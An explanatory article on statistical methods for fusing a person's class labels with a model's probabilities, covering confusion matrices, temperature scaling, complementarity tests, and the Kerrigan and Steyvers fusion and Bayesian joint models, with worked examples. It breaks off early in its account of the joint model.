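# Combining human and AI predictions with confusion matrices and Bayesian joint models

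## What it means to combine a person's prediction with a model's

Combining a person's prediction with a machine-learning model's means using a statistical rule to turn their two answers about the same case into one. Most of the research concerns classification, in which every case belongs to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bear" or "dog" for a photograph, or "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan. People and models often make mistakes on different cases, so a rule that accounts for how each of them errs can be right more often than either one alone.

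*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of a bear that is hard to recognize because of added noise. A person labeled it "dog". VGG-19, an image-recognition network from 2014, gave "bear" a probability of 0.86, which fell to 0.78 after a correction for the network's overconfidence. Combining this with the person's answer lowered the probability to 0.74, so the combined prediction was still "bear".

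In this example, the person gave one word, with no indication of how sure he or she was, and the network gave sixteen numbers, one for each class on the list. Much of the difficulty of combining human and AI predictions comes from this difference in form.

### Assistance, deferral and fusion

A person and a model can share a task in several ways, most of which Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) reduce to three workflows in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*.

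In AI assistance, the person sees the model's output before deciding. For example, a radiologist may consult image-analysis software before writing a report. With the bear photograph, the person would have read "bear, 0.78" before answering and might have changed "dog" to "bear". This is by far the most common arrangement, but the person combines the predictions in their head, and nobody can write down in advance the rule they will follow.

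Deferral sends each case to either the person or the model. In online content moderation, for example, a model often removes what is obviously prohibited and passes ambiguous posts to a human moderator. The ideal router compares the person's probability of being right on the case with the model's probability for its top class, and chooses the party with the higher one. The bear photograph would go to the person only if people got pictures like it right more than 78% of the time. Deferral saves labour because the person sees only some of the cases, but the final judgment on each case comes from one party alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) makes this point when contrasting deferral with methods that integrate both judgments.

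Fusion combines the person's answer and the model's answer into one prediction using a fixed statistical rule. The person and the model each answer every case without access to the other's answer. Astronomers have used fusion to find supernovae by combining volunteers' classifications with those of a neural network. Because it needs a human label for every case, fusion takes more human work when the model could handle most cases alone. The focus here is fusion, with assistance and deferral included for comparison.

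### The basic terms

**Ground truth** is the label that researchers treat as correct when they fit a method and score it. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) used noisy photographs like the one of the bear, with the original pictures' labels from ImageNet, a large public image collection, as ground truth. In medicine, the ground truth may come from a later test or a panel of experts. These labels can be wrong. If 3 in every 100 are mistaken, a classifier that never errs will score 97%, and small differences between very accurate methods will mean little.

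A **confusion matrix** is a table that gives, for each true class, the probability that a labeller answers each possible class. Here is an invented one for a person who sorts animal pictures:

| True class | Answers "bear" | Answers "dog" | Answers "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Cat | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

To fill in the top row, one shows the person 200 bears and counts each answer. If 10 of the answers are "dog", the entry for dog is 0.05. Each row sums to one, and the diagonal holds the rates of correct answers. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the table shows which mistakes are common. This person seldom mistakes a bear for a dog but often mistakes a cat for a dog. Suppose the person says "dog" while a model gives bear 0.50, cat 0.45 and dog 0.05. A fusion rule that uses the table will then favour cat, which was neither the person's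 answer nor the model's top class. The table takes more data to estimate than an accuracy figure does, because with 16 classes it has 256 entries, many of them for rare mistakes.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model assigns 80% to its answer on each of 100 pictures, about 80 of those answers should be right; if only 65 are, the model is overconfident. A model can be well calibrated without being useful. With 16 equally common classes, a model that gives every class a probability of 1/16 on every picture is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions give no information about which class is correct. Calibration also depends on how the cases are grouped, and Nalisnick and colleagues include the grouping in their formal definition. Suppose 50 of the 100 pictures are sharp and 50 are blurred, and the model gets 48 of the sharp ones and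 32 of the blurred ones right. Its overall accuracy matches the stated 80%, but it is underconfident on the sharp pictures (96% right) and overconfident on the blurred ones (64% right).

**Temperature scaling** softens or sharpens a model's probabilities with a single fitted number, the temperature *T*, so that they become calibrated. Kerrigan and colleagues take the method from a 2017 paper by Chuan Guo and others. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and divides by the sum of the results, so that the new probabilities add up to one. If a model gives bear 0.90, dog 0.08 and cat 0.02, the new values are about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10 with *T* = 2, and about 0.992, 0.008 and 0.0005 with *T* = 0.5. Scaling never changes the order of the classes, so the model on its own is as accurate as before, but it does change how much the model's answer counts when a rule weighs it against a person's.

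**Conditional independence** is the assumption that, among cases with the same true class, knowing the person's answer doesn't help predict the model's. Two good labellers can meet this assumption and still agree most of the time, because both are usually right. Suppose the person misses 20% of bears and the model misses 10%. Under conditional independence, both miss the same bear 2 times in 100, since 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. If they both miss 8 in 100, their mistakes have a common source.

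Campagner and colleagues associate the assumption of conditional independence with an idealised setting in which neither party has access to the other's output. Answering separately removes one source of dependence, but two parties who look at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake because of the blur. A rule that ignores this is **double counting**, because it treats evidence that both parties share as two separate pieces of evidence. Suppose that bear and dog are equally likely beforehand and that each party is right 80% of the time on both. One answer of "bear" then makes the odds of a bear 4 to 1, or 80%, and two conditionally independent answers of "bear" make them 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the model is wrong in exactly the same cases as the person, its answer adds nothing, and the correct figure is still 80%, although a rule that assumes independence would give 94%.

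### Complementarity and the pair test

The easiest standard for a combination to meet is to be more accurate than the unaided person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) explains that this is a weak test because many studies passed it with a model that was already more accurate than people. If a person is 70% accurate and a model is 90% accurate, the person can gain 20 percentage points by copying the model every time, while contributing nothing to the prediction.

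Complementarity asks for more. The combination must be more accurate than the better of the human alone and the model alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of loss, a measure of error:

*L*(team) < min{*L*(human), *L*(AI)}

Campagner and colleagues call the same idea "synergy" and split it into two inequalities, one comparing the team with the person and the other comparing it with the model. Under either term, the result is relative to the members' own scores, so a team that scores 40% shows complementarity if its members score 30% and 35%, even though 40% is too low to rely on. The result is also an average over cases whose ground truth is known, so it doesn't directly show whether to believe the person or the model about the next photograph, and an overall gain can hide a loss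 on some subgroup.

Steyvers and colleagues set a harder standard, for which "pair test" is a convenient name. One human plus one model must beat both two humans and two models:

*A*(human, model) > max{*A*(human, human), *A*(model, model)}

where *A* is the accuracy of the combined pair. The two models are different networks, since a second copy of the same one would add nothing. The reason for the test is that a second opinion tends to help whoever supplies it. Complementarity shows that the person gained from a partner. It does not show that the partner had to be a machine.

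One set of invented accuracies separates the two standards:

| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 85% |
| One model | 78% |
| One person and one model | 88% |
| Two people | 90% |
| Two models | 82% |

The mixed pair reaches 88%, which is better than the person's 85% and the model's 78%, so there is complementarity. It fails the pair test because two people together would have reached 90%. The model may still be worth keeping, since neither formula accounts for price, and a model's answer may cost a fraction of a cent and a second radiologist's much more.

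Papers in this literature use "complementarity" for different tests. Steyvers and colleagues (2022) use it for their pair test, so a finding of complementarity in their paper is a stronger claim than one in Ferrario and colleagues. Byun and Wilder (2026) point out in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that they compare the human–AI combination with the single human alone, whereas Steyvers and colleagues compared it with teams of several humans or several models. Results from these papers can be compared only after checking what each combination had to outperform.

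### Earlier methods, and what they lacked

A vote weighted by reliability can't usefully combine the labels of one person and one model. Whenever they disagree, the one with more weight wins, so the result is always that party's label. Kerrigan and colleagues point this out in their review of earlier work. A rule for combining two parties' predictions has to use something that varies from case to case, such as which class the person named or how high the model's probability was.

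Confusion matrices entered the field through medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer errs in compiling patient records when the true answers are unknown. Their data, which *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) reuses as a worked example, came from five anaesthetists who rated the pre-operative health of 45 patients on a four-point scale. The method starts with a rough guess at each patient's true class, such as the most common rating. It computes each anaesthetist's confusion matrix as though the guess were correct, uses those matrices to revise the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene called this procedure "slow but sure". It assumes that the observers' errors are independent of one another given the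 patient's true class. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the model as a simplification of reality that is nonetheless widely used in crowdsourcing, where many online workers label the same items.

Statisticians who worked with expert forecasts took another route, which *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys and critiques. Each expert states probabilities, and the simplest rule, the linear opinion pool, takes their weighted average. If one expert gives "bear" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, equal weights produce 0.7. The average can never exceed the highest probability any expert gave, so two experts who each reach 0.8 on separate evidence average to 0.8, although two independent pieces of evidence of that strength would justify 0.94, as in the odds example above.

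*Bayesian Classifier Combination* (Kim and Ghahramani, 2012) extended Dawid and Skene's model to combinations of computer classifiers and human assessors. Its framework puts prior probabilities on the unknown quantities, and some versions drop the assumption that the sources err independently. An earlier report of the same title (Ghahramani and Kim, 2003) explains that if several poor classifiers make the same mistakes and one good classifier does not, a method that assumes independence tends towards majority voting and favours the poor ones.

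Modelling the dependence is more realistic, but it proved hard in practice and can make predictions worse when there is little data. In one of Ghahramani and Kim's experiments, on a small set of DNA sequences, the independent version had an error rate of 7.6%, a plain majority vote 7.8%, and the version with explicit correlations 9.0%. Ghahramani and Kim suspected that the data were too few and too unbalanced for the version with correlations to learn reasonable values.

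None of this work quite fitted the bear photograph, because Dawid and Skene's model and its Bayesian successors take a label from every source. Using them means reducing the network's sixteen numbers to the word "bear", which loses the difference between a probability of 0.86 and one of 0.51. Ghahramani and Kim had already called an extension to probability outputs "obviously important" but left it for future work.

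Opinion pools, by contrast, need a probability distribution from every expert, as the review *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* assumes. Pirš and Štrumbelj (2019), in *Bayesian Combination of Probabilistic Classifiers using Multivariate Normal Mixtures*, closed part of the gap with a Bayesian method that handles probabilities and correlations together. But it too needs a full set of probabilities from every source, which a person who only says "dog" has not given. Steyvers and colleagues consider it impractical to ask people for a confidence score on every possible label, and Kerrigan and colleagues add that even a single well-calibrated rating is difficult and slow to obtain.

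The two methods the Irvine researchers published in 2021 and 2022 combine the predictions despite the mismatch. The 2021 method uses all of the model's probabilities and a confusion matrix for the person only. The 2022 method assumes that hidden scores underlie both the person's and the model's answers, and it lets the person rate their confidence as low, medium or high.

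## Fusing a model's probabilities with a person's confusion matrix

The 2021 method of Kerrigan and colleagues starts with the model's probabilities and revises them using the person's answer, as a doctor revises the probability of a disease after a test result. If the person answers "dog", how much the probability of a bear should fall depends on how often this person says "dog" when shown a bear, compared with how often they say it when shown a dog or a cat. The person's confusion matrix records these rates.

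### Deriving the formula

Write *h* for the person's label, *m* for the model's full list of probabilities and *j* for a class that may be the true one. The aim is the probability of *j* given both *h* and *m*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, expresses it through three other quantities (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(*j* | *h*, *m*) = P(*h* | *j*, *m*) × P(*j* | *m*) / P(*h* | *m*)

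The denominator is the same for every class, so it only scales the results to add up to one. The difficult term is P(*h* | *j*, *m*), the chance that the person answers *h* when the true class is *j* and the model has produced this particular list of probabilities. Nobody can estimate it by counting, because the model rarely gives two photographs the same sixteen probabilities.

The derivation now assumes that *h* and *m* are conditionally independent given *j*, so *m* drops out of the difficult term and leaves P(*h* | *j*), an entry in the person's confusion matrix. The rest of the derivation is exact. In their restatement of the method, Nalisnick and colleagues also note that this assumption lets an ordinary confusion matrix represent the person.

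Now write φ(*h* | *j*) for the matrix entry and *p*(*j*) for the model's calibrated probability of class *j*. The fusion formula is

P(*j* | *h*, *m*) = φ(*h* | *j*) × *p*(*j*) / Σₖ φ(*h* | *k*) × *p*(*k*)

where the sum runs over all classes *k*. To use it, one multiplies the model's probability for each class by the person's chance of giving that answer if the class were true, and then divides by the total.

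The formula has no separate term for how common each class is. A calibrated model already gives rare classes low probabilities, so their rarity counts once, through *p*(*j*). If a model is calibrated on a collection in which half the animals are bears, its probabilities will still reflect that proportion when it is used on a collection in which bears are rare.

The model's influence changes from picture to picture with its probabilities, but the person's label "dog" carries the same weight whether the photograph is sharp or blurred. Kerrigan and colleagues describe this as combining instance-level information from the model with class-level information from the person.

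They do not expect conditional independence to hold exactly. They accept it because a joint model of the two parties' answers would need more assumptions and parameters, and because earlier work had shown that a rule built on independence can pick the best class even when the assumption is false. They also measured the dependence in two sets of photographs labelled by people, CIFAR-10H, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet-16H, the noisy pictures in sixteen classes. Their measure, conditional mutual information, is the number of bits that the model's top label reveals about the person's label among pictures of the same true class. It is zero under independence, and was between 0.03 and 0.04 on CIFAR-10H. On ImageNet-16H it rose with the noise, from about 0.12 to between 0.31 and 0.36, so the assumption is least accurate on the pictures that are hardest to recognise. Where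 the assumption fails, the formula tends to count shared evidence twice, which makes its probabilities too extreme.

### The bear and the dog

Suppose a person labels a photograph "dog". This person gives that label to 6% of bear photographs, 90% of dog photographs and 5% of cat photographs. The model's calibrated probabilities for the photograph are 0.95 for bear, 0.03 for dog and 0.02 for cat.

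| Class | Chance of the answer "dog" | Model's probability | Product | Fused probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.0570 | 0.67 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.0270 | 0.32 |
| Cat | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0010 | 0.01 |

The fused answer is "bear", with a probability of about 67%. The person's answer of "dog" lowered the probability of bear by 28 percentage points and raised that of dog from 3% to 32%, but the model had given bear a high enough probability to keep it ahead.

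On another photograph the same person again says "dog", and the model gives bear 0.80, dog 0.15 and cat 0.05. The products are now 0.0480, 0.1350 and 0.0025, so the fused answer is "dog", at about 0.73. The person's label and the model's top label are the same as before, but the result is different because the model's confidence has changed.

This person is 15 times as likely to say "dog" when shown a dog as when shown a bear (0.90 / 0.06). So when they answer "dog", the combined prediction stays "bear" only if the model's probability for bear is more than 15 times its probability for dog. That ratio was about 32 in the first photograph and about 5 in the second.

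The three chances in the second column add up to 1.01, which is no mistake, since each belongs to a different true class.

### Estimating the confusion matrix

Using the formula requires first estimating the person's confusion matrix and the model's temperature from data. Kerrigan and colleagues do this with a set of cases that each have the person's label, the model's probabilities and the ground truth. They train the model beforehand on other data.

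Under conditional independence, the confusion matrix and the temperature can be estimated separately. Estimating the matrix requires only the person's labels and the ground truth, and estimating the temperature requires only the model's probabilities and the ground truth. The two estimates can use different pictures, so Nalisnick and colleagues describe the method with one dataset for the model and another for the person.

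The simplest way to estimate the matrix is to calculate a proportion for each pair of classes, such as the share of all bears that the person called "dog". This gets harder as the number of classes grows, because *K* classes have *K*² pairs, which is 100 for ten classes and 10,000 for a hundred. The published version of Kerrigan and colleagues' paper adds that the matrix is specific to one labeller and might have to be estimated again for anyone else.

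With few labels, many entries in the confusion matrix will be zero. Because the formula multiplies these entries by the model's probabilities, a single zero can rule out a class regardless of the model's prediction. Suppose the person has labelled 20 bears, calling 18 of them "bear", 2 "cat" and none "dog". The estimated probability that this person calls a bear "dog" is then zero. The next time they say "dog", the combined probability of bear will be zero, even if the model gives bear 0.999.

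Kerrigan and colleagues avoid this with a prior, which describes what the matrix probably looks like before the data come in. They give each true class (a column of the matrix in their notation) its own Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of numbers that add up to one. The distribution has one parameter per possible answer, set to γ for the correct answer and to β for every wrong one. Under this prior, all mistakes are therefore equally likely, and the person is expected to be equally accurate on every class.

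A Dirichlet prior on the confusion matrix is convenient because updating it amounts to adding counts. The most probable matrix given the data comes from adding γ − 1 imaginary correct answers and β − 1 imaginary answers of each wrong kind to the real answers for each class, then taking proportions. With three classes, γ = 10 and β = 1.5, the imaginary answers to bears are 9 "bear", 0.5 "dog" and 0.5 "cat". Adding 20 real answers (18 "bear", 0 "dog" and 2 "cat") gives 27, 0.5 and 2.5 out of 30, or 0.90, 0.017 and 0.083. Suppose the person now says "dog", the model gives bear 0.999 and dog 0.001, and the person labels dogs correctly with probability 0.90. The fused probability of a bear is then about 0.95, whereas without the imaginary answers it would be zero because the person had never called a bear "dog".

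Kerrigan and colleagues choose γ and β so that the prior's most probable accuracy for the person equals the model's accuracy on its own training data, which is available without collecting any human labels. This is a rough guess, since a network's accuracy on its training pictures is weak evidence of a particular person's accuracy. It will be furthest off for somebody with one weak class, such as a person who is right about 95% of dogs and only 60% of cats. Matching the accuracies also doesn't determine how many imaginary answers to add, and hence how quickly real ones outweigh them. Mallela, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use the same prior in *PLACO*, a method for deciding whose labels are worth paying for, to estimate the matrices of several people.

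### Estimating the temperature

The formula requires calibrated probabilities, but neural networks often give overconfident ones, which can change the fused answer. If the first bear photograph's figures of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 are the network's raw output and the right temperature is 2, scaling turns them into 0.76, 0.13 and 0.11. Bear is then less than 6 times as probable as dog, below the 15 times required for the fused answer to be "bear", so the answer becomes "dog" with a probability of about 0.70. Any temperature above about 1.28 reverses the result.

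A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Overconfident models need a temperature above 1, and underconfident ones need a temperature between 0 and 1. On a logarithmic scale, doubling the temperature and halving it are steps of equal size in opposite directions, so Kerrigan and colleagues put a Gaussian prior on the logarithm of *T*. They centre it at 0.5, which corresponds to a temperature of about 1.65, because they expect deep networks to be overconfident. For the CIFAR-10 models, they set the standard deviation to 0.5, which puts about two-thirds of the prior probability between temperatures of 1 and 2.7. They widen it to 0.75 for the ImageNet models, whose task is harder and whose miscalibration could be worse.

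A computer has to search for the temperature, because it can't be calculated from counts. The search finds the value that best balances the prior against the probabilities the model gave to the true classes. This is called a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and the matrix estimate above is one too. Kerrigan and colleagues also tried a fully Bayesian version, which averages the predictions over many plausible temperatures instead of using just one. It sometimes did better, but it needed more labelled data and more computing, and they kept the simpler method.

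### Estimating both without ground truth

In many fields the true labels are expensive or don't exist. For these cases, Kerrigan and colleagues offer a version that fits the matrix and the temperature using only the person's labels and the model's probabilities on the same cases. It uses expectation-maximisation, the procedure Dawid and Skene used on their anaesthetists' ratings, which alternates between two steps.

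1. Using the current matrix and temperature, apply the fusion formula to every case. The result is a provisional probability for each class.
2. Treat those probabilities as fractional ground truth, and estimate the matrix and the temperature again.

The first bear photograph shows what "fractional" means. The person called it "dog", and its fused probabilities were 0.67 for bear, 0.32 for dog and 0.01 for cat. The second step therefore counts it as 0.67 of a bear, 0.32 of a dog and 0.01 of a cat, all of which the person called "dog". The new matrix comes from adding up these fractions over all the photographs, together with the imaginary answers from the prior. The new temperature is the one that brings the model's probabilities closest to the provisional ones. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

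Unlike Dawid and Skene's procedure, this method keeps the network's probabilities and estimates only one parameter for the network, its temperature, instead of a confusion matrix.

Learning without ground truth requires more human labels than the supervised version. It also relies more heavily on conditional independence, because agreement between the person and the model is now the main sign that either is right. If both mistake huskies for wolves, the method will treat those labels as correct. The method also still depends on ground truth indirectly, since the network was trained on true labels.

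### Simpler and more flexible rules

Kerrigan and colleagues compare the formula with three alternatives. They differ mainly in how much they have to learn from data.

| Method | What it fits | Quantities to fit for *K* classes | For 16 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter matrix | The person's overall accuracy, and a temperature | 2 | 2 |
| Fusion formula | The person's confusion matrix, and a temperature | *K*² + 1 | 257 |
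| Two matrices | A confusion matrix for each party | 2*K*² | 512 |
| Logistic regression | A weight for every input and class | 2*K*² + *K* | 528 |

The last count comes from the equations in the paper's appendix. The paper's summary table instead gives *K*² + 2*K*, which would fit a version with fewer weights on the model's side.

The one-parameter method fills the diagonal of the matrix with the person's overall accuracy and shares the remainder equally among the wrong answers. It needs very little data, but it can't represent a habit such as calling cats dogs. The invented person in the earlier animal table had that habit and answered "dog" for 28% of cats but only 5% of bears. When this person said "dog" and the model gave bear 0.50, cat 0.45 and dog 0.05, the full matrix favoured cat, with a fused probability of about 0.64. The person's overall accuracy is about 82% if the three animals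 are equally common, so the one-parameter matrix assigns about 9% to every kind of mistake. With this matrix, the fused answer is "bear" at 0.36, and cat and dog get 0.32 each.

The two-matrix method errs differently, by reducing the model's output to its top label. It then multiplies the frequency of each class by an entry from the person's matrix and an entry from the model's. The person labeled both of the bear photographs above "dog" and the model labeled both "bear", so this method must give both the same answer. It also has nearly twice as many parameters to learn as the fusion formula, and it did much worse in the image tests.

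Multinomial logistic regression is the most flexible of the four. It computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of inputs and converts the scores into probabilities. The fusion formula turns out to be a special case, which becomes visible when one takes logarithms. With *mⱼ* for the model's raw probability of class *j*,

log P(*j* | *h*, *m*) = log φ(*h* | *j*) + (1/*T*) × log *mⱼ* + a constant

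where the constant is the same for every class. This is a weighted sum. The weights on the person's answer are the logarithms of the confusion matrix, and the weight on the model's log-probability for each class is 1/*T*, with no influence from its probabilities for the other classes. Logistic regression frees all these weights and fits them directly to the ground truth. It can then give the person's answers less weight if they mostly repeat what the model's probabilities already show, which the fusion formula has no means of doing. In some of the image tests this brought slightly lower error rates, but only with several hundred labelled cases.

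More flexible rules are not reliably more accurate in other settings either. *A weighted voting framework for classifiers ensembles* (Kuncheva and Rodríguez, 2014) compared four ways of combining labels, from a plain majority vote up to full confusion matrices. On 73 benchmark datasets, with ensembles of 100 decision trees, the full matrices had the best average rank, but their advantage over plain and weighted voting was not statistically significant. In a simulation with many classifiers, many classes and noisy estimates, the accuracy of the full matrices fell sharply. An ensemble of trees is very different from one person and one model, but in both cases a more flexible rule needs more data to estimate.

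### What two labels can achieve on their own

A weighted vote between one person and one model always returns the label from whichever has the larger weight, so it cannot be more accurate than the better of the two.

Fusion can improve accuracy with just two bare labels, even in a yes/no task, where there is no third class to choose. Kuncheva and Rodríguez show that the weighted vote is the best possible rule for conditionally independent labellers if each is equally accurate on every class and spreads mistakes evenly over the wrong answers. The usual form of the vote also assumes that all classes are equally common. When people or models make more mistakes on one class than on another, a different rule can do better.

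Suppose a radiologist and a model each read the same 200 scans, 100 with a tumour and 100 without. Each correctly classifies 90 of the tumour scans but only 70 of the clear ones, for an accuracy of 160 out of 200, or 80%. Their errors are conditionally independent.

| Rule | Tumours found, of 100 | Clear scans recognised, of 100 | Correct, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either party alone | 90 | 70 | 160 |
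| Report a tumour only if both do | 81 | 91 | 172 |
| Report a tumour if at least one does | 99 | 49 | 148 |

Requiring both parties to report a tumour raises accuracy from 80% to 86%. The rule misses more tumours, because both parties have to catch each one (0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81), but it removes most false alarms, because both parties have to raise one (0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09). *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the same formulas for any number of medical tests. Whether the rule is worth using in a clinic depends on the harm of a missed tumour, which accuracy does not measure.

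The gain comes from cases where the two disagree. Suppose one party reports a tumour and the other doesn't. If there is a tumour, the chance of this is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, and if there is none, it is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The disagreement is therefore evidence that the scan is clear, because these two parties raise false alarms more often than they miss tumours. This holds whichever of them reported the tumour, so the best rule sometimes sides with the radiologist and sometimes with the model, which a weighted vote can't do.

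If both parties had been right on 80 of the tumours and 80 of the clear scans, their overall accuracy would have been the same, but their disagreements would not have helped distinguish tumours from clear scans. A given disagreement would have had a 0.16 chance of occurring on either kind of scan. Requiring both to report a tumour would have found 64 tumours and recognised 96 clear scans, again giving 160 correct answers.

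Campagner and colleagues generalize this to any rule that keeps the shared answer when the person and the model agree. Such a rule beats both of them exactly when the person is right in more than half of the cases where it follows the person against the model, and the model is right in more than half of the cases where it follows the model against the person. In the scan example, the rule follows the radiologist against the model on 30 scans, and the radiologist is right on 21 of them and wrong on 9. The net gain of 12 is the whole improvement over the model, from 160 correct scans to 172. The figures for following the model against the radiologist are identical.

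Campagner and colleagues also point out that the better rule depends on prevalence, the share of cases in which the condition is present. Requiring both reports can help when the condition is rare, because false alarms are then the main danger. Accepting either report can help when it is common. If 160 of the 200 scans had tumours, each party alone would get 172 right, requiring both reports would get 166, and accepting either would get 178. With these error rates, accepting either report becomes the better rule above a prevalence of 70%. A fusion rule that multiplies the frequency of each class by the two matrix entries makes this switch automatically.

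Uneven errors make a gain in accuracy possible but don't guarantee it. If the model were right on 97% of the tumours and 97% of the clear scans, then at equal prevalence it would be best to follow the model in every disagreement, and the radiologist's labels would add nothing to its accuracy. The calculations also assume conditional independence. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* stresses that dependence between two tests directly changes the performance of both the "believe the negative" and "believe the positive" rules.

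### Why the model's confidence matters

Fusion that uses the model's probabilities can improve accuracy even when neither the person nor the model makes more errors on one class than on another. Consider a yes/no task where both answers are equally common and a person is right 75% of the time on each. Two calibrated models are each right 80% of the time. Model A always gives its answer a probability of 0.80. In 60% of cases, Model B gives its answer a probability of 1 and is always right. In the other 40%, it gives its answer a probability of 0.50 and is right half the time.

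Fusing the person with model A leaves accuracy at 80%, because the model's 0.80 always outweighs the person's 0.75 and the fused answer is always the model's. With model B, the fused answer follows the model in the 60% of cases where the model is certain and the person in the rest, so it is right in 60% + 0.75 × 40% = 90% of cases.

Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2021) showed that when classifiers each give a label and a confidence, their individual accuracies do not determine the accuracy of the group, even if they are combined in the statistically optimal way. They also proved how high and how low the group's accuracy can be for given individual accuracies.

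Kerrigan and colleagues' first theorem addresses the same question for a person and a model. It rests on what they call confidence ratios. Let *y* be the true class of a case and *h* the person's answer. The ratios are

*r*(model) = *p*(*y*) / (1 − *p*(*y*))

*r*(human) = φ(*h* | *y*) / (1 − φ(*h* | *y*))

The model's ratio is the odds it gives to the true class. A person who only names a class gives no odds, so the matrix supplies them: the ratio is high if the person's answer is one they usually give to this class, and low if it is a rare mistake. The theorem states that the accuracy of the fused prediction is at least the probability that

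*r*(model) > 1 / *r*(human)

The bear photographs fit this. If the animal is a bear, the person has a 0.06 probability of mistakenly answering "dog", which gives a ratio of 0.06 / 0.94, or about 0.064, and an inverse of about 15.7. To overcome the mistake, the model's odds for bear must exceed 15.7. The fused answer was "bear" when the model gave bear a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19, but "dog" when it gave 0.80, or odds of only 4. If the animal is a dog, the person is right, with a ratio of 9 and an inverse of 0.11, so the model only has to give dog a probability of just over 0.10.

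The theorem as printed needs a further condition. The last step of its proof assumes that the person's chance of answering *h* when the true class is any class other than *y* is at most 1 − φ(*h* | *y*). But these chances are for different true classes, so they need not add up to one. For example, if a person says "dog" to every picture, the chance of "dog" is 1 whatever the true class, so the person's ratio is infinite and the theorem implies a fused accuracy of 100%. The answer carries no information, however, so the fused prediction is the model's own.

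The same proof contains a stronger inequality that does hold for every confusion matrix. It says that the fused accuracy is at least the probability that

*p*(*y*) / max *p*(*k*) > max φ(*h* | *k*) / φ(*h* | *y*)

where each maximum runs over the wrong classes *k*. For the first photograph this compares 0.95 / 0.03, or about 32, with 0.90 / 0.06, which is 15. The simpler version is safe there too, because that person's matrix meets the missing condition. Kerrigan and colleagues add that in yes/no tasks the simpler bound is exact. This is so for a person who is equally accurate on both answers, like the one in the example with models A and B, but not for the radiologist who found 90% of tumours and recognised 70% of clear scans.

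The theorem's main lesson still holds, and temperature makes it easy to see. Changing a network's temperature *T* changes its confidence but not its labels. At a very low temperature, its top probability approaches 1, no ordinary answer from the person can overturn it, and the fused prediction matches the model's. At a very high temperature, its probabilities become nearly equal, and the fused prediction follows the person's answer, provided the person is most likely to give each answer when it is correct. Any gain over both must come from temperatures in between. Kerrigan and colleagues tested a range of temperatures on both image collections and found that the temperature fitted by their method gave a lower error rate than strongly overconfident or underconfident settings. The fitted temperature is not necessarily the best one, especially if the model's and the person's errors are dependent.

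### How estimation errors carry through

The second theorem concerns the errors that arise because the matrix and the calibrated probabilities are only estimates. For each case it compares two products, the true φ(*h* | *y*) × P(*y* | *m*) and the estimated one. Assuming conditional independence, the average difference between them is at most

(error of the confusion matrix) + (calibration error of the model)

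The matrix error is the sum of the absolute errors in the matrix's entries. The calibration error is, for each class, the average gap between the model's probabilities and how often the class actually occurs.

The proof uses the fact that, for numbers between 0 and 1, two products differ by no more than the sum of the differences between their factors. If the true factors are 0.06 and 0.80 and the estimates are 0.10 and 0.85, the products are 0.048 and 0.085. They differ by 0.037, which is less than 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. Averaging this bound over all cases gives the theorem.

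With enough labels, the matrix error shrinks towards zero, but the calibration error may not. A single temperature softens or sharpens all the probabilities together, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident about dogs and underconfident about cats. The theorem guarantees that the total error vanishes only if the calibration method is flexible enough to become exact as data accumulate.

The bound is loose as a practical guarantee. If each of the 256 entries in a sixteen-class matrix is off by 0.01, the matrix error is 2.56, although two products of probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Kerrigan and colleagues note that the matrix term is usually much smaller, and that it can be divided by the number of classes when the classes are equally common, which gives 0.16 in this example.

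The theorem also applies only to the products before the formula divides them by their total, not to the final probabilities. In the first bear photograph that total was 0.085, so an error of 0.01 in the product for dog would move its fused probability by about 0.07. The division changes the products most when the person's answer was improbable given the model's output, as in the disagreements that fusion is meant to settle.

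## A Bayesian joint model of human and machine confidence

The fusion formula gives a person's answer of "dog" the same weight on every photograph, and it treats the person's mistakes as unrelated to the network's. The 2022 model of Steyvers and colleagues drops both simplifications by using the person's confidence rating as well as their label, and by estimating how strongly the person's confidence and the network's are correlated. To do so, it assumes that the person and the network each have a score for every label on every photograph, and describes how these scores produce the answers that researchers can record.

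### From scores to answers

The joint model describes how the data are generated, starting from the true label, even though in practice that label is what one wants to find.

The first step draws two scores for each label, λₕ for the person and λₘ for the network, from a bivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions):

(λₕ, λₘ) ~ N((*aₕ*, *aₘ*), Σ) for the true label

(λₕ, λₘ) ~ N((*bₕ*, *bₘ*), Σ) for every other label

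The scores therefore average *a* for the true label and *b* for each wrong one. Σ contains the spread of the person's scores (σₕ), the spread of the network's scores (σₘ), and the correlation between the two sets of scores (ρ). The further *a* is above *b*, relative to the spread, the better the person or network can tell the true label from the others.

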